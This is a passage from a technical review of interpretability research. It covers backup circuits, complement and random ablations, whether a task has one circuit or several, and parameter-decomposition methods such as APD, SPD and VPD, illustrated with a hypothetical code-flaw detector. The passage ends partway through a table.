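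Whether a left-out part is unused depends on which of the two accounts applies. A truly dormant backup does nothing on ordinary inputs, but a counterweight affects the score on every input where the core is active, even if ablating it rarely flips a verdict.

For the name task, the evidence favours the second account. The backups that Gong and colleagues studied already contributed 0.57 before the ablation, and their contribution grew gradually as more primary heads were ablated. Of the ten heads in the same circuit that Ahmad and colleagues could test, seven followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights. These results don't rule out dormant backups elsewhere.

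Not every circuit has a compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, in four language models. After removing each circuit, the researchers searched again with EAP-IG, and the best new circuits recovered almost none of the behaviour. They note that the search could have missed a backup spread over many more edges.

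### Running the model without the circuit

The most direct way to test whether the left-out parts are unused is to ablate the circuit and run the rest of the network, called the complement. If the complement still detects flaws, the circuit cannot be the whole mechanism.

*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) made this test part of the search. Its learned-mask method, DiscoGP, rewards a circuit for matching the model, for being small, and for leaving a complement that gives every possible answer equal probability. The table shows the accuracy of the circuit and the complement on two of the paper's tasks in GPT-2 Small, each tested with everything outside it set to zero.

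| Method | "Themselves" task: circuit | "Themselves" task: complement | Name task: circuit | Name task: complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 85.2% | 54.6% | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| DiscoGP, edges only | 95.5% | 21.0% | 100% | 57.5% |
| DiscoGP, edges and weights | 98.0% | 26.0% | 100% | 49.2% |

On the name task, ACDC's complement does no better than guessing between two answers, which would score about 50%, but neither does its circuit. The circuit may have one input of an AND gate and the complement the other, so that neither works alone. Alternatively, the circuit may fail under zero ablation because ACDC found it with resample ablation. In either case, the complement's failure doesn't show that the left-out parts are unused.

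Any definition of completeness based only on the complement, such as the one used by Yu and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, measures necessity instead. A circuit with only one input of an AND gate meets this definition because ablating that input breaks the gate, but the circuit still lacks the other input, which the model also needs.

The complements that score 21% and 26% choose the wrong word far more often than guessing would, so they still carry information about the right one. The independence test that Shi and colleagues proposed could catch this, because it checks for any statistical relationship between the complement's performance and the full model's, including a reversed one.

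When researchers test the complement of a detector's circuit (the parts left out), they should report accuracy on flawed and safe inputs separately. Otherwise, a complement that labels every input safe could appear to still work.

### Random sets and pairs

Removing the circuit may make a model fail simply because so many parts are gone. Comparing the result with the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen parts helps rule this out.

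Random sets of the same size may not be a fair comparison, because some heads matter much more than others. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the primary heads in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. When they ablated these sets instead of the primary heads, their score ranked a known backup above another head only about 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The backups were therefore responding to the loss of the primary heads in particular, and not just to damage in general.

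Ablating parts together can also show how they interact. The interaction can be measured by dividing the effect of ablating two parts at once by the sum of their separate effects. This ratio is 1 for the ADDER gate and 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 for an AND gate, because losing either input already breaks the AND gate. Backups push the ratio above 1, since each part seems harmless to remove alone. When Gong and colleagues ablated the primary heads and the backups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects.

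The word "redundancy" can be confusing here. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports ratios of 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples of features in Geneformer, a model of gene activity. It calls this redundancy because the second and third features add little further effect. But if the ratios compare joint effects with summed ones, values below 1 fit an AND relationship, so they are not evidence that one feature can replace another.

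### Removing the same parts from both

Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which ablates the same parts in the circuit and the full model, can reveal backups outside the circuit.

Gong and colleagues used it on a version of the name circuit without its backups. Removing the primary heads reduced the logit difference in both the circuit and the model, but the two drops differed by 0.47. Adding the eight highest-scoring heads to the circuit reduced this gap to 0.24, while adding random heads left it at about 0.50.

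The smallest gap, 0.18, came from choosing the heads that mattered most after the primary heads were removed, whether or not they had mattered before. But ablating those heads also changed the model's predictions on unrelated text much more. So a small gap can come from adding generally important heads instead of the backups for a particular task.

Here is how the results might apply to a code detector:

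| Test | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the circuit | The rest still catches flaws | The left-out parts can do the job too |
| Ablate the circuit | The rest catches no more flaws than chance | The circuit is necessary, but the left-out parts may be too |
| Ablate random sets of equal size | They do as much damage as ablating the circuit | The first test says little about this circuit |
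| Ablate the same subset in both | The model works but the circuit fails | There is a backup outside the circuit |
| Ablate left-out parts, with the circuit on | No verdict changes | They are unused on these inputs, or something in the circuit covers for them |

The last result is the easiest to misread, because ablating A in the detector with two alarms gives the same result. Similarly, ablating the most important activations in the BERT-based text detector usually reduced accuracy only slightly, because other activations carried the same information. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* proves, under certain assumptions, that redundancy can even give one task several faithful circuits with few edges in common.

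### Deleting parts that seem unused

If the parts outside a circuit matter only on rare inputs, ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the damage from deleting them to make the detector smaller or faster. Suppose one flaw in a thousand is caught only by A. The code detector's test set has 236 flawed functions, so the chance that it contains no such flaw is 0.999²³⁶, or about 79%.

Even small changes in the input can change which parts seem to matter. Wu and Barez compared 500-edge circuits extracted from one prompt on the name task, from nine similar prompts, and from the task as a whole. All the circuits shared 66 edges. Another 23 edges were missing only from the first prompt's circuit. Someone who looked only at that prompt would have called those 23 edges unused, though noise in the edge scores may explain why some of them were missing.

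It is also unclear why models have backups. McGrath and colleagues point out that nobody ablates a model during normal use, so the extra parts seem wasteful. They speculate that training occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would favour networks that keep working when parts fail. If backups only helped during training, deleting them afterwards might be safe. But if they also respond to inputs that the primary part misses, as A does for B, deleting them would make the detector miss the flaws in those inputs.

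Before deleting anything, a developer could run the full and reduced detectors on a large amount of real code and inspect the functions on which they disagree. This needs no labels, so it can cover far more code than a labelled test set. The developer could also write functions that should set off one alarm but not the other, since those are the cases where a backup matters.

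## Does each task have one circuit of its own?

A circuit for the code detector could pass every test described so far and still not be unique, because a second search might find a different circuit that also passes. It might also not be specific to finding flaws, because the model might use the same circuit to add numbers or answer science questions. Researchers have tested for both properties in language models that copy words, supply names, do arithmetic or answer exam questions, but not in detectors.

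### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a circuit changes when only the vocabulary does. In their task, a model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and has to supply the sixth. They sorted the words into four bands by how common they were in the models' training text, and added a control group drawn from all four. For each of the five groups, they ran ACDC three times on each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion weights), using fresh words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

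They measured how far two circuits A and B overlap by dividing the number of edges in both by the number in either:

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is the Jaccard index. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edge in common.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own group | Accuracy on other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
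| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In every model, circuits from the same band overlap slightly more than circuits from different bands, so word frequency affects which edges ACDC keeps. But two circuits from the same band still differ greatly, and each circuit works almost as well on the other groups' words as on its own. A researcher who compared only the edges might have reported a separate mechanism for rare words.

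The circuits are not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the more common words, while circuits from the more common bands scored only 72% on the rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words kept more edges. In a second task, matching verbs to subjects, the circuits again transferred well, but those for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

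The 75 circuits also have a common core. In the 1.4B model, the edges found for all five groups score only 12% alone. In every model above 70M, adding the edges found for at least three groups closes at least 99% of the gap to the full circuit. Most edges found for only one group look like noise, since about 90% of them appeared in just one of the three runs.

Two of the supporting tests are weaker than they look. In one, Bayat Makou and colleagues added "band-specific" edges to the strict core. These edges raised accuracy on other bands by 81–97% as much as on the band they were meant to be specific to. But the reported gains equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, so the test probably added all the remaining edges, many of which other bands share. In the other test, they swapped the model's internal state at the last token between prompts from different bands. In the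 four larger models, the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time. But these swaps were near the end of the network, where the model may already have computed the answer, so they are little evidence of how it did so.

### Scoring by node or by edge

The strict core scores 12% under edge-level scoring, which keeps only the edges in the circuit. Many studies instead use source-level scoring, which keeps every edge out of a node if the circuit contains any of them.

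Suppose a head in the code detector identifies length checks and sends its output to five later MLP blocks, but the circuit contains only one of those edges. Edge-level scoring would ablate the other four. Source-level scoring would leave them on, so its score would partly reflect connections excluded during the search.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that source-level scoring raised the strict core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest, from 12% to about 97%. The core has few edges but touches many nodes, so keeping every edge out of those nodes restores much of the model. Source-level scoring can therefore make almost any two circuits look equally good.

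### Could the tests have found a real difference?

To check whether their tests could have detected a difference between bands, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated whether the model should copy the word that had followed an earlier occurrence of the query, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

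Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. The researchers therefore knew, before they looked for any circuits, that the two rules relied on different parts of these six models.

The circuits reflected this, with an average overlap of 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules, where chance would give 0.14. Adding the edges specific to one rule had no effect on the other. The method can therefore detect a clean split between attention and MLP blocks. In a large pretrained model, two mechanisms might share most of their parts, which would make them harder to tell apart.

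### Searching for circuits that don't overlap

The circuits for copying differed by accident. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes a search that makes them differ on purpose. It starts with the learned-mask method DiscoGP. After finding one circuit, the researchers ran the search again with an extra penalty:

λ · (1/N) · Σ pₑ, summed over every edge e in the circuits already found

Here N is the number of edges in the model, pₑ is the probability that the switch for edge e is on, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search can still reuse an old edge, but only if the edge improves the circuit enough to outweigh the penalty.

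On the task of supplying a name in GPT-2 Small, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each got every answer right with everything else set to zero. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. On the other tasks, which included grammar and completing Python documentation, the circuits scored between 91% and 100%, and each pair overlapped by 5% to 11%.

These results show that an edge list is not unique. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* goes further and argues, on weaker evidence, that the model contains several mechanisms that are all active in normal use.

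Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges. The two name circuits share 96, about twice as many. When the researchers removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though the rest of the model contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. Either the second circuit depends on some of the shared edges, or it works only when much of the model is switched off. Either way, it is not an independent mechanism that can do the task inside the running model.

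Repeating the search 20 times gave circuits with an average of 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Only 11 edges, about 1% of each circuit, appeared in all of them, but 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common. Those 11 edges alone gave more than 90% accuracy, so this experiment also found a shared core.

### A three-edge circuit

The researchers then looked for the smallest working part of that core. They found three edges that alone give the right name 86.7% of the time. The edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the value of one attention head in layer 10, and from that head to the output.

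Wang and colleagues found that this head lowers the score of the right name in the full model. It may give the right name here because the circuit has no edges into the head's query or key. The head should therefore attend equally to every token, as in Drori's pronoun circuit. If it lowers the score of each name it attends to, the name that occurs twice has its score lowered more, which leaves the other name with the higher score. This explanation is only an inference from the three edges.

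The researchers found sparse, accurate circuits without any of the three core edges when they split the task by the order of the names and searched for a circuit on each half separately. However, splitting the task makes it easier, because the answer is always the first name mentioned in one half and always the second in the other. A circuit could succeed on either half without detecting which name is repeated.

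How much circuits vary also depends on the search objective. When the researchers trained Edge Pruning to match the full model's output on the name task, the two least similar circuits had an overlap of 0.34. When they trained it only to give the right name, the lowest overlap was 0.06. Matching the full output is more restrictive because the circuit must also reproduce the probabilities of other words. But it doesn't remove the variation, since ACDC also uses the full model's output and its circuits still depended on the order of testing.

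### When two models seem to share a circuit

Researchers also compare circuits between models, for example to see whether further training has changed a detector's mechanism. Sheng and Fu (2026) tested such comparisons in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, using transformers trained to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero.

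Sheng and Fu ranked each model's 1,024 attention heads by the number of connections in the circuit that ran through them, and compared the top tens. The overlap was 0.67, which means the top tens shared eight heads. But many heads had the same number of connections, and the program broke ties by taking the head that came first in its list. Because both models' heads were listed in the same order, this favoured the same heads in both. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, leaving the circuits and the scores unchanged, the overlap fell to 0.03.

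The answer also depends on what researchers compare. The most important groups of connections had an overlap of 0.163 between the two models, almost the same as the random baseline of 0.155. Even a high overlap can be close to chance. Two extractions from the same model had an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, but random sets of the same size scored 0.75 to 0.77 in the sparse model.

The word "circuit" could mean several things. Sheng and Fu extracted a compact core of neurons and attention channels, a wider graph that also includes the parts routing information to and from that core, and a graph pruned to a fixed limit on loss. These contain different kinds of nodes, so their percentages cannot be compared. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report which graph they extracted, the selection and tie-breaking rules, and a random baseline.

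Separately trained models can work the same way even if their circuits overlap little, because nothing in training requires head 5 of one model to do the same job as head 5 of another. To show that two detectors share a mechanism, researchers would have to compare what the parts do, not just where they are.

### Components that every task needs

The most direct test of specificity is to ablate the circuit for one task and measure the damage to another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports this test on five models, including Gemma-2-2b, the model in the running example. The six tasks are addition, true-or-false logic, supplying a name, answering a question about the colour of an object, easy science questions, and hard science questions.

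The researchers extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, keeping the 10% of nodes with the highest scores. A task's circuit, S, contains every node that appears in at least half of these. They measured consistency as the average share of an example's circuit Cᵢ that belongs to the task circuit:

reuse = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

To measure specificity, they set a circuit's nodes to zero and recorded the fall in accuracy. For a task A, the specificity gap is

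fall on A from ablating A's circuit − average fall on A from ablating the other tasks' circuits

A gap of zero means ablating A's own circuit damages A no more than ablating the circuit for something else. The table gives the results for two ways of scoring the nodes.

| Nodes | Scoring method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
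| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Component circuits are therefore consistent but barely specific, while neuron circuits are specific but inconsistent. Mean ablation gave similar results for component circuits. In Gemma-2-2b, circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features behaved much like neuron circuits, so switching to more interpretable units did not produce circuits that were both consistent and specific.

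The lack of specificity partly comes from the choice of nodes. With EAP-IG, more than 90% of the nodes in the Gemma circuits were MLP blocks. Gemma-2-2b has only 26 of these, and a circuit with 10% of its components has 23 nodes. If two tasks' circuits each contain 20 of the 26 blocks, they must share at least 14. Setting 20 MLP blocks to zero would also ruin almost anything the model does. A component circuit extracted from the code detector in this way would probably contain most of the same blocks, so we would learn very little from it about security flaws.

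The model with the fewest neurons has about 229,000, so each example's circuit has at least 23,000. Even with reuse of only 3.9%, about 900 of these neurons belong to the task circuit. If the searches had picked neurons at random, almost none would have recurred in half of the examples. The rest of each example's circuit may be specific to that example, or may just be noise in the scores.

The circuit depended on the extraction method as much as on the task. Component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average.

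Some tasks were exceptions to the general pattern. Ablating the neuron circuit for supplying a name did not reduce accuracy on that task. Addition seemed to have components specific to it even at the coarser level. When the researchers removed the components that were in the circuit for addition but not in another task's circuit, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and an average of 25% on the other tasks.

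True-or-false logic is the closest of the six tasks to detection. Its component circuits recurred across examples, but ablating them did little more damage than ablating a similar random set. Three of the five models scored below 70% on this task before ablation, and guessing would score about 50%, so they had little accuracy to lose.

### Why circuits made of edges look more specific

Other studies have found clear differences between tasks. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, extracted edge circuits for ten tasks in five models, again including Gemma-2-2b. Arithmetic circuits generally did poorly on language tasks such as verb agreement, and language circuits generally did poorly on arithmetic. Calculating in digits and calculating in words gave similar circuits. Spelling out an expression without calculating its value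 gave a different circuit, so the circuits did not depend only on the input.

Rai, Geva and Yao found much the same in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026). In Llama-3.1-8B, an addition circuit with 5% of the edges had a normalised score of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on a task of remembering which object is in which box.

These results can be consistent with the lack of specificity in component circuits, because the tests measure different things. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests whether a task needs the nodes in another task's circuit, while the edge studies test whether another task's circuit is sufficient to do the task. Suppose an early MLP block in the code detector feeds one head that finds length checks and another that conjugates French verbs. Ablating the block damages both abilities, but a circuit that keeps only the edge from the block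 to the length-check head can't conjugate a verb.

For a detector, it therefore makes sense to test specificity at the level of edges or neurons, and in both directions. Kisako and colleagues caution that a small number of edges may be important to many tasks, so two circuits can have low overlap and still depend on the same few edges.

Sheng and Fu found task-specific nodes by comparing proofs that need one logical rule with proofs that combine several. They took the circuit for a combined proof, removed the nodes it shared with the single-rule circuits, and ablated the remaining nodes. In a sparse model, accuracy on the five combined tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the single rules stayed above 99%. A similar test for the code detector could compare functions whose flaw depends on two conditions with functions that test each condition separately.

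### One task name, several mechanisms

A single circuit can also cover more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of addition and box task examples and extracted one circuit from the mixture. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, at least as well as the circuits extracted for each task alone. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither. The search had joined two circuits, which was not apparent from the score.

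The same could happen with a code detector, since the model may recognise different kinds of flaw in different ways. A circuit extracted from all kinds of flaw together could have an excellent faithfulness score without isolating any one of those ways.

Rai and colleagues tested whether this happens within ordinary tasks by making variants of four tasks, changing features such as sentence structure, the number of people mentioned, or the position of the answer. They extracted a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that variant and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

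They counted a transfer as failed if the score dropped by more than sampling noise could explain, so some of these failures may be small. Transfer in only one direction may just mean that one circuit includes what the other needs. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms.

Edge overlap would not have identified them reliably. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for different word bands overlapped by only 0.37 on average, yet they still performed fairly well on each other's tasks. The tasks and models differ, but the comparison suggests that researchers should run each circuit on the other's inputs before deciding that the two are different mechanisms.

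Rai and colleagues also tried to find the groups without labels. They scored every edge on each example, grouped examples with similar scores, and extracted a circuit for each group. This method separated different tasks completely. In the seven hardest pairs, it put the two variants mostly in different groups, but the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants in only four. For the remaining pairs, it was not consistently better than splitting the examples at random. For a detector, it would be worth comparing the groups with known types of flaw, but further tests would be needed before treating them as mechanisms.

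### What could a circuit still tell us?

The meaningful object may be the core that many circuits share. The copying experiments support this, because the core contains a mechanism that researchers already had reason to expect. Olsson and colleagues had earlier described how transformers copy: some heads record which token came before each position, and others use that record to find an earlier match and copy what followed it. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that heads of both kinds were over-represented in the strict core of the larger models.

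But the definition of a core can be too strict. Requiring an edge to appear in all five groups' circuits gave 12% accuracy in the largest Pythia model, while requiring three gave nearly the full score. A core can also consist of parts that every task needs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that 17 components in Llama-3.2-3B were in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Researchers studying a detector would want edges that recur across repeated searches and are absent from the circuits for other tasks.

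A task may instead have several equivalent circuits, with each search returning one of them. Redundancy makes this likely, as in the detector with two alarms. Researchers could then report how often each edge appears across many searches instead of publishing one diagram. But different circuits don't necessarily correspond to different mechanisms in the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons the circuits might vary: the search is unstable, several small circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, or the model itself has several working pathways. They have direct evidence for only the first two.

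The most sceptical view is that we learn nothing from a circuit beyond the behaviour it reproduces. Masks can find working circuits in random networks, a three-edge circuit can produce the right name through a head that normally lowers the score of that name, and one circuit can combine two unrelated tasks. This view is hard to rule out if the only evidence for a circuit is its score on the examples used to find it.

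It doesn't fit all of the evidence, though. In the two-rule experiment, the circuits separated along lines that earlier ablations had established. In the proof models, removing the nodes specific to combined proofs damaged those proofs but not the simpler ones. From these circuits, the researchers learned something about the inside of the model that they could check in another way. A shared core is the most useful thing to look for when a detector has one narrow job, such as recognising unchecked string copies. A detector for every kind of security flaw may well need several circuits, and researchers would have to test each separately.

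## Can the weights themselves be divided into used and unused?

The circuits described so far consist of nodes and edges, so a claim that a detector uses a fifth of its network is about those, not about weights. Ablating nodes can't show which weights the detector uses, because one weight matrix can serve many purposes. Suppose an MLP block in the code detector picks up both buffer sizes and French verb endings through the same matrix. Leaving the block on counts the whole matrix as used for finding flaws, including whatever matters only for French.

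Switching single weights on and off doesn't solve the problem. A weight can contribute to several computations, just as one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars. A single computation can also be spread thinly over thousands of weights in several layers.

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to get around this. Researchers write the weights as a sum of simple pieces, chosen so that the network needs as few pieces as possible on any one input. They can then sort the pieces into used and unused for that input. The pieces may overlap, since each can contribute to every entry of a matrix. (The papers call them components or subcomponents, but they are not attention heads or MLP blocks.)

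### A two-by-two example

The simplest kind of piece is a rank-one matrix, built from two vectors u and v. Its entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. Given an input x, the piece outputs u multiplied by the number v · x. The output therefore depends only on the component of x along v, and it always lies along u.

The identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, is the sum of two such pieces. With a slash between the rows:

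[1 0 / 0 1] = [1 0 / 0 0] + [0 0 / 0 1]

| Input | First piece's output | Second piece's output | Pieces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | First |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | Second |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Both |

On the input (1, 0), the second piece outputs zero, so deleting or halving it would not change the matrix's output. The piece is unused on that input, but the matrix needs it to give the right output for (0, 1).

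We could also split the same matrix differently:

[1 0 / 0 1] = [½ ½ / ½ ½] + [½ −½ / −½ ½]

Under the new split, (1, 0) needs both pieces, while (1, 1) needs only the first. The weights alone give no reason to prefer either split. The original split needs fewer pieces per input if the network mostly receives inputs like (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new split needs fewer if it mostly receives (1, 1) and (1, −1).

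### Attribution-based decomposition

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed dividing the weights into pieces that add up to the original weights, are each as simple as possible, and are needed in as small a number as possible for each input. The paper calls the first property "faithfulness", which is different from what a circuit's faithfulness score measures. If the pieces add up to the original weights, all of them together must behave exactly like the network, but this doesn't show that the few pieces judged important for an input can reproduce the network's answer.

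Their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), appeared in January 2025. Each piece P is a set of weights as large as the entire network, so that one piece can hold a fact stored across several layers. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

faithfulness loss = average of (θ − Σ P)² over all weights

minimality loss = D( output with θ, output with the top k pieces )

simplicity loss = Σ σᵖ, over the singular values σ of the active pieces

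Here θ is the network's original weights and D measures the difference between two outputs. APD chooses the top k pieces for each input by estimating their importance from gradients, much as EAP does for edges. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it acts along each of its directions. A rank-one matrix has only one nonzero singular value, so the simplicity loss (with p below 1) favours pieces of low rank.

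APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with small errors. One network approximated 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, too few for each function to have its own.

APD was hard to extend. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) point out in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that splitting a network into 1,000 pieces would take as much memory as storing 1,000 copies of it. Researchers also have to choose k, the number of pieces in use, before they know what it should be, and APD worked only for a narrow range of settings. Finally, gradients are often a poor guide to what would happen if a piece were removed.

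### Random ablation

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), from June 2025, deals with the memory problem by using rank-one pieces within single matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million weights, but a rank-one piece of it takes only 3,840 numbers to store. However, researchers have to group the pieces afterwards to recover any mechanism that spans several of them.

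SPD replaces both k and the gradient estimates with a learned importance g for each piece on each input. An importance of 1 means that the piece has to stay fully on, and 0 means that it can be removed. Small helper networks predict these values. During training, SPD multiplies each piece by

m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. It trains the partly ablated network to match the original's output, while penalising the sum of gᵖ and any gap between the sum of the pieces and the original weights.

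A piece with an importance of 0 can therefore be fully on, fully off or anywhere in between. This catches pieces that seem unimportant only under one particular ablation. In the toy detector, for example, random strengths would break the cancellation between parts c and d, so training would have to raise the importance of both.

Too large a penalty can make a necessary piece look unimportant. In the identity example, suppose the input is (1, 1) and the second piece has importance g. The average squared error in the second output is (1 − g)² / 3. If the penalty is λg, the sum of error and penalty is lowest at g = 0.85 when λ is 0.1, and at g = 0.10 when λ is 0.6, even though the correct output requires all of the piece. Bushnaq and colleagues saw this in their experiments. When the penalty was too high, importance values fell far below 1 and the match with the original network got worse.

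With suitable settings, SPD recovered the mechanisms of all the toy networks, including some on which APD had failed. One network compressed five features into two numbers and passed them through a two-by-two identity matrix. SPD could have split that matrix into 20 pieces but used only two, and both were needed on nearly every input because the five features point in five different directions. In the network with 100 functions, the matrix leading into the neurons split into 100 pieces, one per function. The matrix leading out of them split into 50 pieces that acted together as a single unit. So the weights in some matrices may not divide into used and unused.

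Christensen and Smith (2025) extended SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They decomposed GPT-2 Small using two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. Only 96 pieces were active, which they describe as a 99% reduction in size. When they suppressed the pieces specific to one athlete, the model became much less likely to name that athlete's sport, with little effect on the other sentence. They caution that an attention head with no active query or key pieces still runs and spreads its attention evenly, so they don't compare the 99% reduction with results from pruning.

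### Adversarial ablation

Choosing strengths at random rarely produces the worst combination. Suppose the output goes wrong only when ten particular pieces are below half strength and ten others are above it. Random ablation would produce that combination about once in a million attempts.

This turned out to be a real problem in language models. When Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained decompositions with random ablation alone, they could find strengths for the supposedly unimportant pieces that made the match with the original model worse than chance. Their new method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), searches for such strengths during training. An optimiser adjusts r to make the output as different from the original as possible:

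adversarial loss = maximum over r of D( output with W, output with the pieces scaled by m )

Training then changes the pieces and their importance values to reduce this loss. VPD also keeps the random ablations, with equal weight.

The strict test excludes decompositions that only memorise answers. Such a decomposition could use a separate piece to produce the right output on each training text, plus one more piece to make the total equal the original weights. Each text would need only one piece, but we would learn nothing from the pieces about how the network works. An adversary could expose this by switching on the pieces that belong to other texts.

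However, as with circuits, an unrestricted adversary could break even a good decomposition by exploiting noise, which here comes from inactive computations that share the same neurons. To discourage this, VPD carries its adversarial strengths over from one batch of training texts to the next and adjusts them only slightly each time. For evaluation, the researchers apply the same strengths to every text in a batch.

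VPD also has a remedy for pieces that combine two unrelated computations. It adds a penalty for each piece of

n · log₂(1 + n)

where n is roughly the number of times the piece is important in a batch. One piece used eight times costs about 25, while two pieces used four times each cost about 19 together. Training therefore favours splitting the piece.

### A language model in pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They left out the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, and decomposed the remaining 24 matrices, which contain about 28 million weights. The decomposition allowed for up to 38,912 pieces, but only 9,972 were important more than a negligible amount of the time. The model needed an average of 205 pieces at each token, or 2.1% of the 9,972.

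Rebuilding the 24 matrices exactly would take up to 18,432 rank-one pieces, their maximum combined rank. If the matrices have full rank, as trained matrices usually do, the 9,972 pieces must leave out a good part of the weights. This is the closest the study comes to finding weights that are never used, at least on the kinds of text in the training data.

The table shows how well the pieces reproduce the model's predictions. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss as the pieces.

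| What is switched on | Loss on new text | Point in original training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Every piece | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The rise from 2.71 to 2.94 is larger than it looks, because the original model needed the last 88% of its training to close that gap. Some combinations of the supposedly "unused" pieces can also completely change the output. In an adversarial search for such combinations, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every such attack, but they expect a better one could withstand more than this.

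They also compared VPD with transcoders, the networks that Circuit Tracer substitutes for MLP blocks. VPD gave a lower loss for the same number of active units, however they counted the units. But they had trained VPD to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's activations. When they trained both on the final output, the advantage disappeared. One set of transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. VPD was more stable, though. Transcoders trained on clean activations raised the loss by about 3 when their inputs contained errors from earlier transcoders, while VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 across three such conditions.

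Repeating the decomposition from new random starting values gave noticeably different pieces. The directions that matching pieces read and write had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means identical. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.6 to 0.8. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, whether part of the weights counts as "used" depends partly on how they are divided, as in the two splits of the identity matrix.

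The pieces also span multiple attention heads. One pair of query and key pieces makes tokens attend to recent tokens, and its weights are spread over several of the six heads in its layer. A search that can only keep or remove whole heads could not isolate this computation.

### Six pieces or 150?

Adversarial ablation can also test a circuit made of these pieces. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces behind this prediction in two ways. In one search, they turned off everything outside the circuit, as most learned masks do. In the other, they gave the pieces outside it random or adversarial strengths.

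| Pieces outside the circuit during the search | Circuit size | Probability of "her", circuit alone | Probability of "her", others set adversarially |
|---|---|---|---|
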